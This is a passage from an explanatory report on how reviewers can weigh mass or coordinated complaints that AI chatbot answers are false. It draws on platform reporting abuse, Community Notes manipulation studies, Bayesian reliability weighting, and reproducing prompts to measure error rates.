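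The board had some reason to count comments, because it wanted to know what residents thought of the fees. A reviewer deciding whether an AI answer is false has much less reason to count complaints, since the answer's accuracy doesn't depend on how many people dislike it.

### Organised false reports on social platforms

Social media companies have dealt with this problem for years, because their "report" buttons can get a post or an account removed. Gleicher (2021), in *Meta’s Adversarial Threat Report*, describes a network in Vietnam that falsely reported activists and other government critics to get them removed from Facebook. It sent hundreds, and sometimes thousands, of complaints against its targets. Meta (2022) removed a Russian network that had repeatedly reported people in Ukraine and Russia for invented violations to try to silence them. The Vietnamese network relied mainly on authentic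 and duplicate accounts, so requiring complainants to be real people would not have stopped all of it.

Most abuse reports on the question-and-answer site Yahoo Answers seem to have been honest. *The Social World of Content Abusers in Community Question Answering* (Kayes, Kourtellis and colleagues, 2015) studied 10 million reports from 2012 and 2013. Yahoo did not limit how many reports a user could make or penalise false ones, but the number of reports a user filed still correlated with the number that human inspectors upheld, at 0.80 for questions and 0.92 for answers. Kayes and colleagues concluded that a report was very likely to be valid.

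That conclusion goes a little further than the correlation supports, because the correlation does not measure the share of reports that were valid. Even if inspectors had upheld exactly one in five of each user's reports, the correlation would still have been 1. The correlation does suggest that few people filed large numbers of baseless reports. Yahoo's inspectors also checked each report before deleting anything, which may have made false reporting pointless.

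The two findings are compatible because most people who file reports may be honest even when a small network files nearly all the reports against one activist. A site-wide average is therefore of little use to a reviewer judging a sudden burst of complaints against a contested target.

Even honest reports can mislead a reviewer who only counts them. Kayes and colleagues found that people who posted more also attracted more valid reports, so they subtracted the number expected at each user's level of activity from the number that user actually received. Yahoo had suspended about 64 per cent of the 1 per cent of users with the highest adjusted scores, compared with just over half of the 1 per cent with the most reports. Complaints about AI need a similar adjustment, because an answer that a million people saw will draw more complaints than an equally bad one that a thousand saw. About 40 per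 cent of the users Yahoo suspended had never been reported, so a lack of complaints is weak evidence that an output is harmless.

### What four hundred letters prove

Suppose a chatbot tells people that a company's magnesium tablets contain only half the magnesium stated on the label. Reviewers know from past cases that 1 in 100 outputs of this kind is deceptive, so the odds are 1 to 99 before anyone complains. They also know that an independent complaint is four times as likely to arrive if the output is deceptive as it is if the output is not. Bayes' rule, the standard way to update a probability on new evidence, then multiplies the odds by four for each independent complaint:

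odds after *n* independent complaints = (1 ÷ 99) × 4ⁿ

After one complaint, the odds are 4 to 99, a probability of about 4 per cent. After three, the probability is 39 per cent. After five, the odds are 1,024 to 99, a probability of about 91 per cent.

Suppose instead that the company emails its customers a prepared letter, and 400 of them send it in. Nobody has tested the tablets, and the customers' decision to write depends on the email and on whether they like the company, and hardly at all on what is in the tablets. After reading one letter, the reviewers therefore learn almost nothing from the other 399. If they count all the letters as one complaint, the probability that the output is deceptive rises to about 4 per cent. If they multiplied the odds by four for each letter, they would put the odds of deception at more than 10^238 to 1.

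Even counting the letters as one complaint may give them too much weight. If the company would have sent the same email about an accurate answer, its campaign is no evidence either way, and the probability should stay at 1 per cent.

Reviewers also need to check the factor of four. Some subjects, such as the ranking of presidents that Bailey objected to, make people angry whether or not the answer is fair. If a complaint is only one and a half times as likely when the output is deceptive as when it is not, five independent complaints raise the probability of deception to about 7 per cent rather than 91. Reviewers could adjust the factor for a complainant's past accuracy.

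Even at a probability of 4 per cent, the 400 copies of the letter together deserve one proper investigation. Here a laboratory could settle the matter by testing the tablets. Reviewers can still use the number of people who saw an answer to decide which case to investigate first, because a widely seen falsehood does more damage.

This method has a serious weakness because people can exploit it by disguising copied letters. Five letters that a chatbot has rewritten to look unrelated would raise the probability to 91 per cent, while 400 openly copied ones leave it at 4 per cent. Reviewers therefore can't treat different wording as a sign of independence. Asking when and how each person came across the answer is more useful. A customer who complained a week before the company sent its email was not prompted by it. If five customers can show separate conversations from before the campaign, reviewers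 should count them individually, even if they all later signed the prepared letter.

Complaints can also rest on the same evidence when nobody has organised them. If five people complain about a chatbot's mistake after reading the same newspaper article, and none of them has used the chatbot, they add no evidence beyond what the article reported.

### Why genuine victims organise too

When a model gives thousands of people the same false answer, they all have the same complaint. Sharing a letter is sensible, especially if some of them find formal writing difficult. Many will not know that the answer was false until a journalist or campaign group tells them, so their complaints will all arrive shortly afterwards.

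*Detection and Characterization of Coordinated Online Behavior* (Mannocci, Mazza and colleagues, 2024) reviews 125 papers and notes that people with very different motives use the same techniques. Protesters, boycotters and democratic institutions handling an emergency coordinate online, and so do disinformation campaigns. Facebook's definitions of a violation have always required more than coordination. In 2018 Facebook prohibited groups from working together to mislead others about who they were or what they were doing. A 2021 rule covered groups of mostly authentic users who organise to break its policies systematically and cause harm.

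Before calling a mass complaint abusive, reviewers should look for the same kind of additional evidence, such as false names, invented conversations, or instructions to claim a confusion people never felt. They can reasonably ask an organiser for the call to action and the name of whoever paid for it. The consultant who took credit for the Southern California campaign did not answer the newspaper's questions about who funded it. An honest group can usually answer easily, although employees who complain about their own company's chatbot may have good reason to stay anonymous. Silence about funding therefore justifies closer checking but doesn't prove bad faith.

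### Identity and prior complaints

Proof of identity helps most against letters signed with other people's names. The CFPB now requires anyone who opens an online account to verify an email address and a mobile phone number. It also tells third parties to disclose their involvement. According to Orrick's *CFPB announces changes to address ‘flaws’ in consumer complaint system* (2026), the agency plans to validate addresses too. Cooley's *CFPB Adds Disclosures to Consumer Complaint Portal* reports that industry groups wanted it to go further and monitor or restrict complaints from the same internet address.

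Each of these checks excludes some people. A phone check excludes people without a phone of their own, and an address check makes it harder for people without a settled home to complain. A limit on complaints from one internet address could block everyone in a library or homeless shelter after the first few. People who complain for a relative may also struggle, and the CFPB says it is preparing help for the adult children of ageing parents and the spouses of service members.

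People who fear retaliation need to keep their names from the company they are complaining about, but this makes it harder for the company to challenge false complaints. According to Next TV's *PTC*, Fox objected that it was impossible to tell how many complaints about an episode of *Family Guy* were bogus because the FCC removed names and addresses. The Parents Television Council replied that the FCC should discount any bogus complaints, but that the 16 Fox had identified were no reason to ignore hundreds of thousands of others.

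A random sample would resolve much of this disagreement. Reviewers would keep the names confidential, contact perhaps 100 complainants by more than one route, and publish how many confirm that they wrote the complaint. Most people would then face no extra check. The Southern California agency's approach was sound, but it needed far more than five replies.

A process can also ask people to complain to the company first. Since February 2026, the CFPB has shown warnings that tell people to do this and has required them to agree to statements about their eligibility, even when their complaint concerns a mortgage or a debt collector. The National Consumer Law Center's *Despite new hurdles, consumers should continue to submit complaints* (2026), a joint press release from consumer groups, calls these statements "legally dubious" and argues that the notices will intimidate people with genuine problems.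 According to Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB Announces Major Overhaul of Consumer Complaint System* (2026), the center also objected that the changes announced in June add unnecessary "friction".

Native Finance's *CFPB Tightens Complaint Portal Rules for Credit Report Disputes* reports that the CFPB will also stop processing a complaint if a credit bureau indicates that the person did not dispute the matter with it first. This lets the bureau end a complaint against itself. If an AI complaints process adopts a similar requirement, it should accept the complainant's own evidence of having tried to resolve the matter with the company. Wolf River could have met such a requirement, since it had already tried Google's correction tools.

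### Proof of personal effect

California's unfair competition law once let a private person sue on behalf of the general public over deceptive business practices, even if the practices had not affected that person. In November 2004 voters approved Proposition 64, which limits private suits to people who have suffered an injury and lost money or property because of the practice. Its supporters wanted to stop "shakedown lawsuits", in which lawyers sued for clients who had never bought the product or even seen the advertisement.

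How much protection remains depends on what counts as a loss. In the California Supreme Court's *Kwikset Corp. v. Super. Ct*, buyers complained about locks labelled "Made in U.S.A." that contained foreign parts or were partly assembled abroad. A lower court held that the buyers had lost nothing, because they had received the locks and did not claim they were defective or overpriced. The Supreme Court disagreed, holding that a buyer has lost money if a false label persuaded them to buy a product they would not otherwise have bought.

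Consumer Watchdog, a campaign group, objects that Proposition 64 stopped public interest organisations from using the law against unfair or deceptive businesses. The same financial-loss test would have awkward results for AI. Wolf River could point to cancelled contracts, but Holmen would have to show that a false story that he had murdered his children had cost him money. Someone who relied on a free chatbot's bad medical advice might have no financial loss.

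Even a looser requirement that complainants be personally affected would exclude many useful witnesses. In 2014 the advocacy group Women, Action, and the Media collected reports of harassment on Twitter for three weeks. *Reporting, Reviewing, and Responding to Harassment on Twitter* (Matias, Johnson et al., 2015) found that 317 of the 811 reports were genuine, and that most of those came from bystanders or people acting for the victim. Because anyone could submit a report, the group also received some from people who wanted to silence an account or waste the reviewers' time.

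Reviewers could use the complaints form to ask whether the complainant believed the AI's answer, is the subject of it, or noticed the error on someone else's behalf. They could then investigate bystanders' reports without counting bystanders among the people misled. A doctor who spots a dangerous dosage in a chatbot's answer has not been deceived, but may be the only person able to recognise the mistake.

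### Transcripts and duplicates

A transcript lets reviewers compare complaints and judge the disputed line in context, but strictly requiring one can shut out people who need help. In 2014 Twitter accepted only web addresses as evidence and rejected screenshots. Matias and colleagues found that this failed victims whose harassers posted private information and then deleted it. Chatbot users face a similar problem if they have cleared their history or heard the answer from a voice assistant.

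A form can instead accept the approximate date, the account and the question, so the developer can find the log. It should also let people explain the problem in their own words. Shim and Jhaver (2024), in *Incorporating Procedural Fairness in Flag Submissions on Social Media Platforms*, randomly assigned 2,936 people to 54 versions of a reporting form. Participants felt they had more of a voice when the form included a text box, and they found the process more transparent when the form displayed the rules. They also suggested protection against false reports. The experiment measured how fair the forms seemed, so it doesn't show whether either feature makes complaints more accurate.

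Grouping duplicates saves reviewers the most work and turns nobody away, but it can hide a good complaint among bad ones. If one of the 400 letters about the magnesium tablets came from a chemist who had attached a laboratory report, software that matched the text of the letters would probably put it with the rest. Reviewers should group complaints by the output and the alleged error, keep every attachment, let people ask for separate treatment, and tell everyone in the group the result.

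### Limits, fees and deposits

A limit on the number of complaints per person is easy to enforce, but it penalizes people who encounter many violations. Austria's data protection authority refused to act on a complaint from a man who had sent it 77 similar complaints about different companies in about 20 months. *Austrian data protection authority slammed by CJEU* (2025), by the campaign group noyb, says the authority had set a limit of two complaints a month.

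The case reached the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) as *Österreichische Datenschutzbehörde v F R* (C-416/23, 2025). Article 57(4) of the GDPR lets an authority refuse "excessive" requests or charge a reasonable fee for them, but the authority must prove that they are excessive. The court held that this provision covers complaints, and that their number alone can never make them excessive. The authority must show that the person acted with abusive intent, since a man who complains 77 times may have had his requests ignored by 77 companies.

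The judges said that a person might reveal such an intention by, for example, filing a flood of complaints about many companies with which they have no necessary connection, if other evidence, such as the complaints' content, shows an aim of paralysing the authority. They also rejected the argument that one person's complaints took up too much staff time. EU governments must give their authorities enough resources to handle the complaints they receive.

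Someone who makes few requests may still be acting in bad faith. In March 2026 the CJEU held that a company may refuse even a person's first request for their personal data as excessive, according to DLA Piper's *CJEU rules that a single DSAR can be refused as abusive* (2026). The case involved a man who signed up for an optician's newsletter and asked for his data less than two weeks later.

A limit on how many complaints each person can file would do nothing about the magnesium letters, because each of the 400 customers wrote only once. It is more useful against someone like the Denver caller, but it should apply only to repeated complaints about the same output.

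Fees and deposits deter people with little money more than those with plenty. If each complaint about the tablets required a £10 deposit, the company could reimburse all 400 customers for £4,000. Someone on a low income might decide not to risk £10 on a complaint that could fail, and a refundable deposit would not help someone who doesn't have £10. The CJEU's approach is fairer, because it keeps complaints free until an authority has shown that someone is abusing the process. The authority may then charge a fee or refuse to act, but it must give reasons and its choice must be proportionate. It may start with a fee, which interferes less with the person's rights than a refusal.

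## Weighing reports by the reliability of those who file them

The calculation for the magnesium tablets multiplied the odds of deception by four for every independent complaint, no matter who sent it. But some people report carefully while others report anything they dislike. Reviewers can allow for this by checking how accurate each person's earlier reports were, or by looking for agreement between people who usually disagree.

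### Turning a record into a weight

A reporter's likelihood ratio measures how much their report should change a reviewer's mind:

likelihood ratio = share of bad outputs they flag ÷ share of good outputs they flag

Someone who flags 80 per cent of the bad outputs they see and 20 per cent of the good ones has a ratio of 4, so their report multiplies the odds that an output is bad by four. Someone who flags 60 per cent of both has a ratio of 1, and their reports add no information. Someone who flags 20 per cent of bad outputs and 80 per cent of good ones has a ratio of a quarter, so their report is mild evidence that the output is fine.

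If the reports are independent, reviewers multiply the ratios. Starting from odds of 1 to 99, reports from people with ratios of 4, 9 and 1 raise the odds to 36 to 99, a probability of about 27 per cent.

Silence can also count as evidence. If the first reporter reads an answer carefully and doesn't flag it, the odds that it is bad fall to a quarter of what they were (20 per cent divided by 80). But most people who say nothing never checked. If the same reporter checks only one answer in ten, they flag 8 per cent of bad outputs and 2 per cent of good ones. Their report still multiplies the odds by four, but their silence lowers the odds by only about 6 per cent.

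After Facebook began letting users flag fake news, Tschiatschek, Singla and colleagues (2017) built this calculation into an algorithm called Detective, described in *Fake News Detection in Social Networks via Crowd Signals*. Detective estimates how likely each story is to be fake from who flagged it and who saw it without flagging it. It multiplies that probability by the number of people the story has yet to reach, and sends the highest-scoring stories to an expert. It then uses the expert's verdicts to update its record of everyone who saw those stories.

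Detective also tests unproven users. Suppose one user is slightly better than a coin toss, and another is either always right or always wrong. A system that relies on its best current guess may follow the first user forever and never learn about the second. Detective instead draws an estimate of each user's accuracy at random from the range that the evidence allows, so it sometimes relies on the second user and learns which kind they are. A system for handling complaints needs something similar, or it will only ever act on reports from users it already trusts.

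In a simulation on a network of 4,039 Facebook users, Detective performed almost as well as a version that was given every user's accuracy in advance. It kept working even when most users were spammers, whereas a method that weighted all users equally got worse as the number of spammers grew. The test was fairly easy, though, because the simulated spammers were wrong 90 per cent of the time and never changed their behaviour. Once Detective had identified them, it could treat their reports as evidence for the opposite.

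### Earning trust in order to abuse it

An attacker who wants a true answer removed would behave well first, and could spend months reporting obvious errors. Suppose the attacker's account flagged 45 of 50 outputs that reviewers judged bad and 5 of 50 that they judged good. The account is then 9 times as likely to flag a bad output as a good one. If the attacker owns three such accounts and reviewers treat them as independent, three reports against the true answer raise the estimated probability that it is deceptive from 1 per cent to 88 per cent.

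Getting caught does the organiser little harm. One more false report brings each account's record to 6 good outputs flagged out of 51 and lowers its ratio only from 9 to about 7.7.

Reviewers can cap the weight given to any one person's reports, count accounts that repeatedly report together as one, and keep separate records for separate subjects, so that a record of spotting wrong dates adds no weight to reports on medical questions. They can also give recent reports more weight. Each defence has a drawback. A cap reduces the influence of a toxicologist who is right nearly every time, and a heavy penalty for one recent error may discourage an honest person from reporting a doubtful case.

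### How Community Notes looks for agreement

Community Notes, the fact-checking programme on the social network X, relies on agreement across viewpoints. Volunteers write short notes that add context to misleading posts, and other volunteers rate each note as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). In *Birdwatch*, Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022) described the original system, from when X was called Twitter. They found that people who saw the notes it selected were significantly less likely to reshare the posts.

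The model predicts the rating that user *u* will give note *n*:

predicted rating = μ + iᵤ + iₙ + (fᵤ × fₙ)

- μ is the general tendency of all raters to call notes helpful.
- iᵤ is this rater's generosity, which is negative for a harsh rater.
- iₙ is the note's own helpfulness, after the model has allowed for everything else.
- fᵤ is the rater's viewpoint, and fₙ is the note's. Their product is positive when the two lean the same way and negative when they lean opposite ways.

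The model searches for the values that best reproduce all the ratings at once, with a penalty for large values. The viewpoint scale emerges from who tends to agree with whom, without any data on people's politics. The core model publishes a note only if iₙ reaches 0.40 and fₙ lies between −0.5 and 0.5, though X applies further checks.

Suppose μ is 0.17, about its value on X, and many raters of average generosity have viewpoints of either +0.5 or −0.5. If everyone calls a note helpful, the model gives it an iₙ of about 0.83 and an fₙ of 0, so it passes. If only one side calls the note helpful, iₙ is about 0.33 and fₙ is 1, so it fails both tests.

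The note can also fail when nobody objects. If only the +0.5 side rates it and everyone there likes it, either the note's quality (iₙ) or its politics (fₙ) could explain the ratings. The penalty on iₙ is five times as heavy as the one on fₙ, so the fit attributes the ratings mostly to politics. The note ends up with an iₙ of about 0.37 and an fₙ of 0.92, and a thousand more supporters from the same side would not help it.

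The penalty also holds back notes with few ratings. Laprevotte (2026), in *Needs More Ratings*, calculates that it works like adding about nine ratings of zero helpfulness to every note:

iₙ = average × k ÷ (k + 8.97)

Here *k* is the number of ratings, and *average* is the mean rating after subtracting the raters' generosity, the effect of viewpoint, and μ. By this formula, a note that everyone calls helpful, with an average of 0.83, needs nine ratings to reach 0.40, while a note with an average of 0.5 needs 36.

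This caution leaves many notes unseen. X had published only 8.3 per cent of notes by January 2025, after an average delay of 26 hours. In *Community Notes undermoderate polarizing content by design creating risks in electoral processes*, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2026) compared 1.9 million notes with ideological data from 13 countries. They blame the design for leaving polarising posts without notes.

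### The 2025 manipulation study

In *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (November 2025), Truong, Wu and colleagues tested how easily a minority of raters could block good notes. They ran X's open-source algorithm on more than 15,000 simulated datasets. A typical one contained 20,000 notes, 10,750 raters and 1.84 million ratings, spread among notes and raters much as they are on X. Because they had set each note's true helpfulness themselves, they could count the algorithm's mistakes.

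The algorithm made many mistakes with honest raters. In the larger datasets, where each rater had seen a small fraction of the notes, it failed to publish 30 to 40 per cent of the helpful ones even under fairly favourable conditions. When 2,000 raters each rated all of 2,000 notes, it failed to publish only 1.3 per cent. Some other settings also differed, but sparse ratings probably explain much of the gap.

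The researchers then added bad raters, who rated unhelpful notes honestly but reversed their ratings of helpful ones. Coordinated bad raters reversed their ratings only for helpful notes that leaned one way. When they made up about 20 per cent of all raters, the algorithm published none of the helpful notes on the targeted side but treated the other side's notes as before. Uncoordinated bad raters, who attacked every helpful note, made the whole system fail when they reached about 12 per cent of all raters.

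The study's headline range of 5 to 20 per cent depends on how the honest raters behave. Truong and colleagues found that the share of coordinated bad raters needed to suppress 90 per cent of the targeted helpful notes was 19 per cent in the most resistant case and 5 per cent in the most vulnerable. The attack was easier when honest raters were more polarised or rated mainly one side's notes.

The range also depends on several other assumptions. The bad raters recognised helpful notes without error and voted against every target they rated. Viewpoints fell along a single line, with two camps of equal size, and the notes themselves were not polarised. The bad raters were also scattered among the notes at random, so the percentages refer to everyone who rates notes. Five per cent of the 1.15 million raters in X's data would be about 58,000 people, but an organiser who can direct followers to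 one note needs far fewer.

CJR's *Get Noted* (2025) describes a Telegram channel that asked its more than 160,000 subscribers to rate a note on one of its own posts as unhelpful. The note was public at the time and lost that status about a day later. The reporters found at least twenty similar appeals from this channel and another. The timing suggests the appeal may have worked, but it does not show how many subscribers voted or whether the note would have lost its status anyway.

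A simulation cannot show how many people on X behave like the bad raters, or how honest raters would respond once they noticed. It also provides little evidence about safeguards outside the parts that Truong and colleagues tested. X looks for accounts that rate the same notes suspiciously often, recalculates scores without its most active raters, and requires helpful ratings from both sides.

Complaints desks can learn from a test of an algorithm that discards raters whose ratings match its final decisions less than two-thirds of the time. This filter removed most uncoordinated bad raters as long as they made up less than about 12 per cent of all raters. Above that share, they had changed the final decisions, so their ratings appeared reliable. When the bad raters coordinated, most of the people the filter removed were honest.

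### Judging raters by the result they helped produce

Since September 2022, X has also tied volunteers' right to write notes to how often their ratings match a note's eventual outcome. Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues argue in *Auditing the Auditors* (2026) that this taught people to guess the majority's view. After the change, the share of raters on the minority side fell from 41.6 to 36.2 per cent, and controversial posts received fewer notes than other posts. Among 1,202 people active before and after, the correlation between sharing a note's viewpoint and rating it helpful dropped from 0.79 to 0.53.

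That drop could also mean that people had begun to judge notes less by their politics, as X wanted. Elon Musk also bought Twitter in October 2022, the month the comparison begins. Alimohammadi and colleagues found a larger shift towards the majority among established users than among newcomers, which supports their explanation but doesn't rule out a reaction to the new owner.

One proposal is to trust raters whose judgements are stable once the model has accounted for their viewpoint and generosity, even if they often disagree with the majority. In *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes*, Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026) examined a similar weighting and found that it favours extreme partisans. Someone who always votes with their own side or calls every note helpful is very predictable, while moderates with complicated opinions look erratic.

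Goyal and colleagues instead multiply iₙ by a number for each rater, which measures how closely that person's ratings follow a note's quality after the model removes the effect of politics. On 45 million real ratings, their version needed 26 to 40 per cent fewer ratings to match the standard model's accuracy. They judged each model's accuracy against its own later estimates. They also simulated attacks in which raters with established records all voted against good notes from the other side. These attacks shifted the notes' scores 8 to 39 per cent less under their version than under the standard model.

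This is a useful improvement, but attackers with good records still did damage, and the estimate of quality still comes from the raters. A complaints desk can often avoid this circularity by scoring complainants against independently checked facts, such as a laboratory result. On questions that no one can check, it has the same problem as X.

### X's response to faked agreement

An organiser can also fake agreement across viewpoints. *Gaming Consensus* (Selvam, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) showed that accounts could first build rating histories that made them look politically diverse, and then all support the same note. The paper's calculations on past data suggest that fewer than ten such ratings could have lifted up to 10.7 per cent of notes with below-median scores over the threshold, if the core model had been the only defence. This is like building a good record before abusing it, except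 that the accounts build a reputation for disagreeing with each other.

X, where several of the researchers work, responded by adding a second score, which it now calculates from ratings by volunteers it has invited to rate. It holds a note back if this score differs too much from the usual one. An organiser can send accounts to a note but cannot easily get X to invite them. If X invited 1 per cent of raters at random, the organiser would need about 100 times as many accounts.

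Since late 2025, X has also used a scoring model that allows notes to be published with fewer ratings. Meta has adopted X's approach, and its Oversight Board said in March 2026 that verifying the company's protections against gaming would require continuing data on how the notes work in practice.

### Publishing by precedent

In November 2026 Laprevotte proposed publishing a note once the evidence for it is stronger than what was enough for earlier notes. The rule uses X's estimates of the raters but ignores X's score for the note. For each side of the viewpoint scale, it measures the strength of support, the strength of opposition, the number of ratings, and the number of raters far from the centre. It measures support and opposition relative to each rater's usual generosity and caps how much any single rating can count.

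A note must pass four tests:

1. It does at least as well on all eight measures as five notes that X has already published.
2. No note that X has rated unhelpful does at least as well as it on all eight.
3. Its total support is at least 3.0, or roughly eight typical ratings.
4. It would still pass the other tests if one more rater on either side opposed it as strongly as the cap allows.

Laprevotte replayed 857,256 notes written between November 2025 and August 2026. The rule published 105,019 of them, while X published 91,670. The rule published 75.4 per cent of the notes that X did, plus 35,945 that X had not. When both published a note, the rule was faster by a median of 0.9 hours.

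Laprevotte judged the added notes by ratings from people to whom X had shown notes at random. They called the added notes helpful 85.8 per cent of the time, close to the 86.5 per cent for notes that only X published but below the 90.8 per cent for all of X's published notes. Some decisions also came too early, since about a third of the added notes that the rule published before X's two-week deadline for final decisions no longer passed by then.

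The rule has mathematical guarantees that X's core model lacks. A supportive rating can never make a note lose its place, whereas a lukewarm one sometimes can under X's model. If the rule accepts one note, it must also accept any other that does at least as well on all eight measures. One extra opponent cannot make a published note fail the first three tests, which form its basic qualification. These guarantees hold only if the estimates of raters and the list of precedents stay fixed and people add ratings without changing old ones. They don't cover a group of opponents.

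Laprevotte also simulated attacks by accounts with established histories, using a reconstruction of X's core model without its other safeguards. The table gives the percentage of targeted notes that each attack removed or published.

| Accounts | Removed: core model | Removed: with precedent rule | Published: core model | Published: with precedent rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24.4 | 5.6 | 0.2 | 2.7 |
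| 5 | 66.4 | 52.5 | 4.0 | 17.7 |
| 20 | 92.6 | 91.8 | 66.5 | 69.3 |

The precedent rule protects well against one hostile account but hardly at all against twenty, and it helps small groups get a note published. A stricter version, which also leaves out one supporter, cuts the success rate of five promoters from 17.7 to 11.9 per cent but adds only 19,927 notes.

Getting a bad note published is much like getting a false complaint upheld, and removing a good note is like blocking a genuine complaint. A complaints process that copied the rule would therefore miss less deception when attackers are few, but it would also wrongly suppress more outputs. It would have to choose its precedents carefully, because a new precedent can only make later notes easier to publish. If manipulators won several early cases, they would lower the standard for every later complaint.

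### Applying both methods to AI outputs

Everyone who rates a note on X reads the same words, but often only one person sees a particular chatbot answer, so the Community Notes model would rarely have nine ratings for it. A chatbot may tell one customer flatly that the magnesium tablets are half strength and tell another that some reviewers have doubts about them. Reviewers could group answers that make the same claim, but then they would be treating the flat statement and the hedged one as equally bad.

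A better method would be to show one saved conversation to an invited panel, which campaign organisers can't flood with volunteers. The members need to have rated the same examples before, because otherwise nobody knows who usually disagrees with whom. Such a panel is slow and fairly expensive, and the user has to agree to let strangers read the conversation.

Agreement across viewpoints shows that a complaint persuades different kinds of people, but not that it is true. Court records could settle Wolf River's case without a politically balanced panel. The two sides would probably never agree on Bailey's complaint about the ranking of presidents, so the answer would stay up. Requiring agreement protects lawful answers from partisan campaigns, but it also protects a deceptive answer if only one side objects to it.

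A personal record is more practical when reports are scarce, because a single report from a reliable person carries weight. It suits consumer groups, doctors and others who report often. Most people complain only once and have no record, so reviewers should start them at the average ratio for past first-time complainants rather than at zero.

Reviewers also have to work out the ratio from incomplete information. They see what a person reported, but usually not the answers that the person read and left alone. If they can estimate how common bad outputs were among those the person saw, they can use the share of reports they upheld:

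likelihood ratio = odds that a report is upheld ÷ odds that an output the person saw was bad

Suppose reviewers uphold half of someone's reports. If 1 in 100 of the outputs that person saw was bad, they were 99 times as likely to report a bad output as a good one, which makes them an excellent reporter. If half the outputs were bad, the ratio is 1, and they did no better than someone choosing outputs at random. Reviewers can therefore infer little about a person's complaints against a better chatbot from their success rate on an error-prone one.

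Detective used its weights only to choose which stories an expert should read first, and the expert made the decision. If a complaints desk does the same, an attacker with a carefully built record can waste an investigator's time but can't get a true answer removed without a check. The desk should also investigate some low-weight reports at random, because a newcomer who is right has no other way to earn a record.

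## Testing whether an output misled anyone

An investigator can check for each way of manufacturing confusion, such as leading questions, cropped screenshots and coached witnesses. The checks can also help honest complainants by showing that a developer has blamed a user for an error its system makes without provocation.

Suppose the maker of the magnesium tablets sends in a screenshot of a chatbot answer that describes the tablets as half strength. A laboratory finds them full strength, so the answer is false. The investigator still needs to know what prompted the answer and how many other people received it.

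### Recovering the whole conversation

The investigator first obtains the complete conversation, the model version, any instructions or memories saved in the account, any uploaded files, and the web pages the chatbot consulted. A screenshot might leave out an earlier message that asked for a mock health warning, or a saved instruction to assume that every supplement company lies.

Cropping is often innocent, since a phone screen shows only a few lines and people hide private details. The investigator should ask for the missing part before drawing any conclusion from its absence.

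A company or campaign group should also disclose every prompt it tried. If a chatbot gives a false answer once in 1,000 runs on average, someone who asks 3,000 times has a 95 per cent chance of getting it at least once. The resulting screenshot looks like one from a customer who asked once. Ordinary customers rarely keep records of their prompts, and investigators shouldn't demand them.

### Running the prompt again

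The investigator then enters the same prompt many times, starting a new conversation each time, to find out whether the complainant picked out a rare answer. Neutral wordings show whether the question itself produced the falsehood. The results for the tablets might look like this:

| Question | Runs | False answers | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why do these tablets contain only half the magnesium they claim? | 3,000 | 1,200 | 40% |
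| How much magnesium do these tablets contain? | 3,000 | 3 | 0.1% |
| Are these tablets any good? | 3,000 | 0 | 0% |

If the maker used the leading question, they exaggerated a real fault, because the chatbot occasionally makes the same mistake when nobody suggests it. The leading wording doesn't excuse the 40 per cent, because a worried customer who has heard a rumour might ask exactly that question, and a good system would correct the premise.

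Small counts leave a lot of uncertainty. With three false answers in 3,000 runs, the true rate could plausibly lie anywhere from 0.02 to 0.29 per cent. A count of zero doesn't mean that the error never happens. If the true rate were 0.1 per cent, the chance of 3,000 accurate answers in a row would be:

0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

The investigator can therefore be about 95 per cent confident that the rate is no higher than 0.1 per cent, but cannot rule out any lower rate. This limit is roughly three divided by the number of runs. It assumes that the runs are independent and resemble what users do.

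Neutral wordings should come from real users' questions where possible, because an investigator may guess wrongly what people ask. In the Munich case, Google's own autocomplete suggested the search, which had at first looked loaded.

Software that grades the answers can also distort the count. If it wrongly flags one accurate answer in 1,000, it will produce about three false alarms in 3,000 runs, as many as the real errors in the table's second row. A person should read every flagged answer, plus a sample of the others to check for errors the software missed.

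The developer may also have changed the model since the complaint, or corrected the answer as soon as the complaint arrived. Investigators need access to the original version, because failing to reproduce the problem in a newer one is weak evidence against the complainant.

### From an error rate to a number of people

An error rate becomes more useful once the investigator knows how many people ask each question:

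expected false answers = number of times users ask × error rate

Suppose the developer's logs show that users ask the leading question 200 times a month, ask how much magnesium the tablets contain 100,000 times, and ask whether they are any good 400,000 times. The leading question then produces about 80 false answers a month, while the magnesium question produces about 100, even though its error rate is 400 times lower. The question about whether the tablets are any good produced no errors in testing, but it could still produce up to 400 false answers a month, so the investigator should use any further runs to test it.

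Almost any error can look negligible if the investigator divides by a large enough number of conversations. Very few people ask a chatbot about Arve Hjalmar Holmen, so a false murder story about him would appear in a tiny share of all conversations even if everyone who asked about him received it. The investigator should calculate the error rate among people who asked about the subject and report the total number of false answers beside it.

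Some errors matter even if they are rare. If a health chatbot gives a dangerous dose once in 100,000 answers and users ask about that drug five million times a year, about 50 people a year receive the dangerous answer. An investigator would need to run the question roughly 300,000 times for a 95 per cent chance of seeing the error at least once. For dangers like this, searching the logs makes more sense, and one well-documented case should be enough to start an investigation.

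### Asking whether anyone relied on it

A false answer may reach thousands of people without changing what any of them do. Wolf River could cite cancelled contracts as evidence, but the only reader Walters could point to was a journalist who never believed the accusation.

Staged testimony is harder to detect than a leading prompt, because an investigator can't check it by running it again. Records from before the complaint, such as a cancelled order or an email asking the company about the claim, can help show whether a witness was misled. The investigator can also interview witnesses separately and ask what they remember before showing them the disputed answer. If several witnesses use the same unusual phrase, they may have learned it from the organiser, though they may also have read the same news report.

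A complainant shouldn't have to prove that anyone relied on the output, just as the FTC doesn't have to show that anyone was misled. Evidence of reliance is more useful for deciding how urgent a case is.

### Surveys with a control group

Surveys are most useful when an answer is literally true but may leave a false impression. Suppose a chatbot truthfully says that "more than 100 hospitals use this skin cream", but the hospitals buy it for nurses with dry hands. A complainant argues that the sentence makes people think doctors treat patients with the cream.

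The investigator recruits 400 people who might buy skin cream and randomly splits them into two equal groups. The test group reads the chatbot's original answer, and the control group reads the same answer without the sentence about hospitals. The investigator asks both groups what they understood from the answer about who uses the cream and why.

In the test group, 60 people (30 per cent) say that doctors treat patients with it, but so do 36 people (18 per cent) in the control group, who never saw the sentence. They may have guessed, or they may trust anything that looks medical. The sentence itself accounts for only the difference, which is 12 percentage points. The 95 per cent interval around that difference is:

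12 ± 100 × 1.96 × √(0.30 × 0.70 ÷ 200 + 0.18 × 0.82 ÷ 200) = 12 ± 8.3

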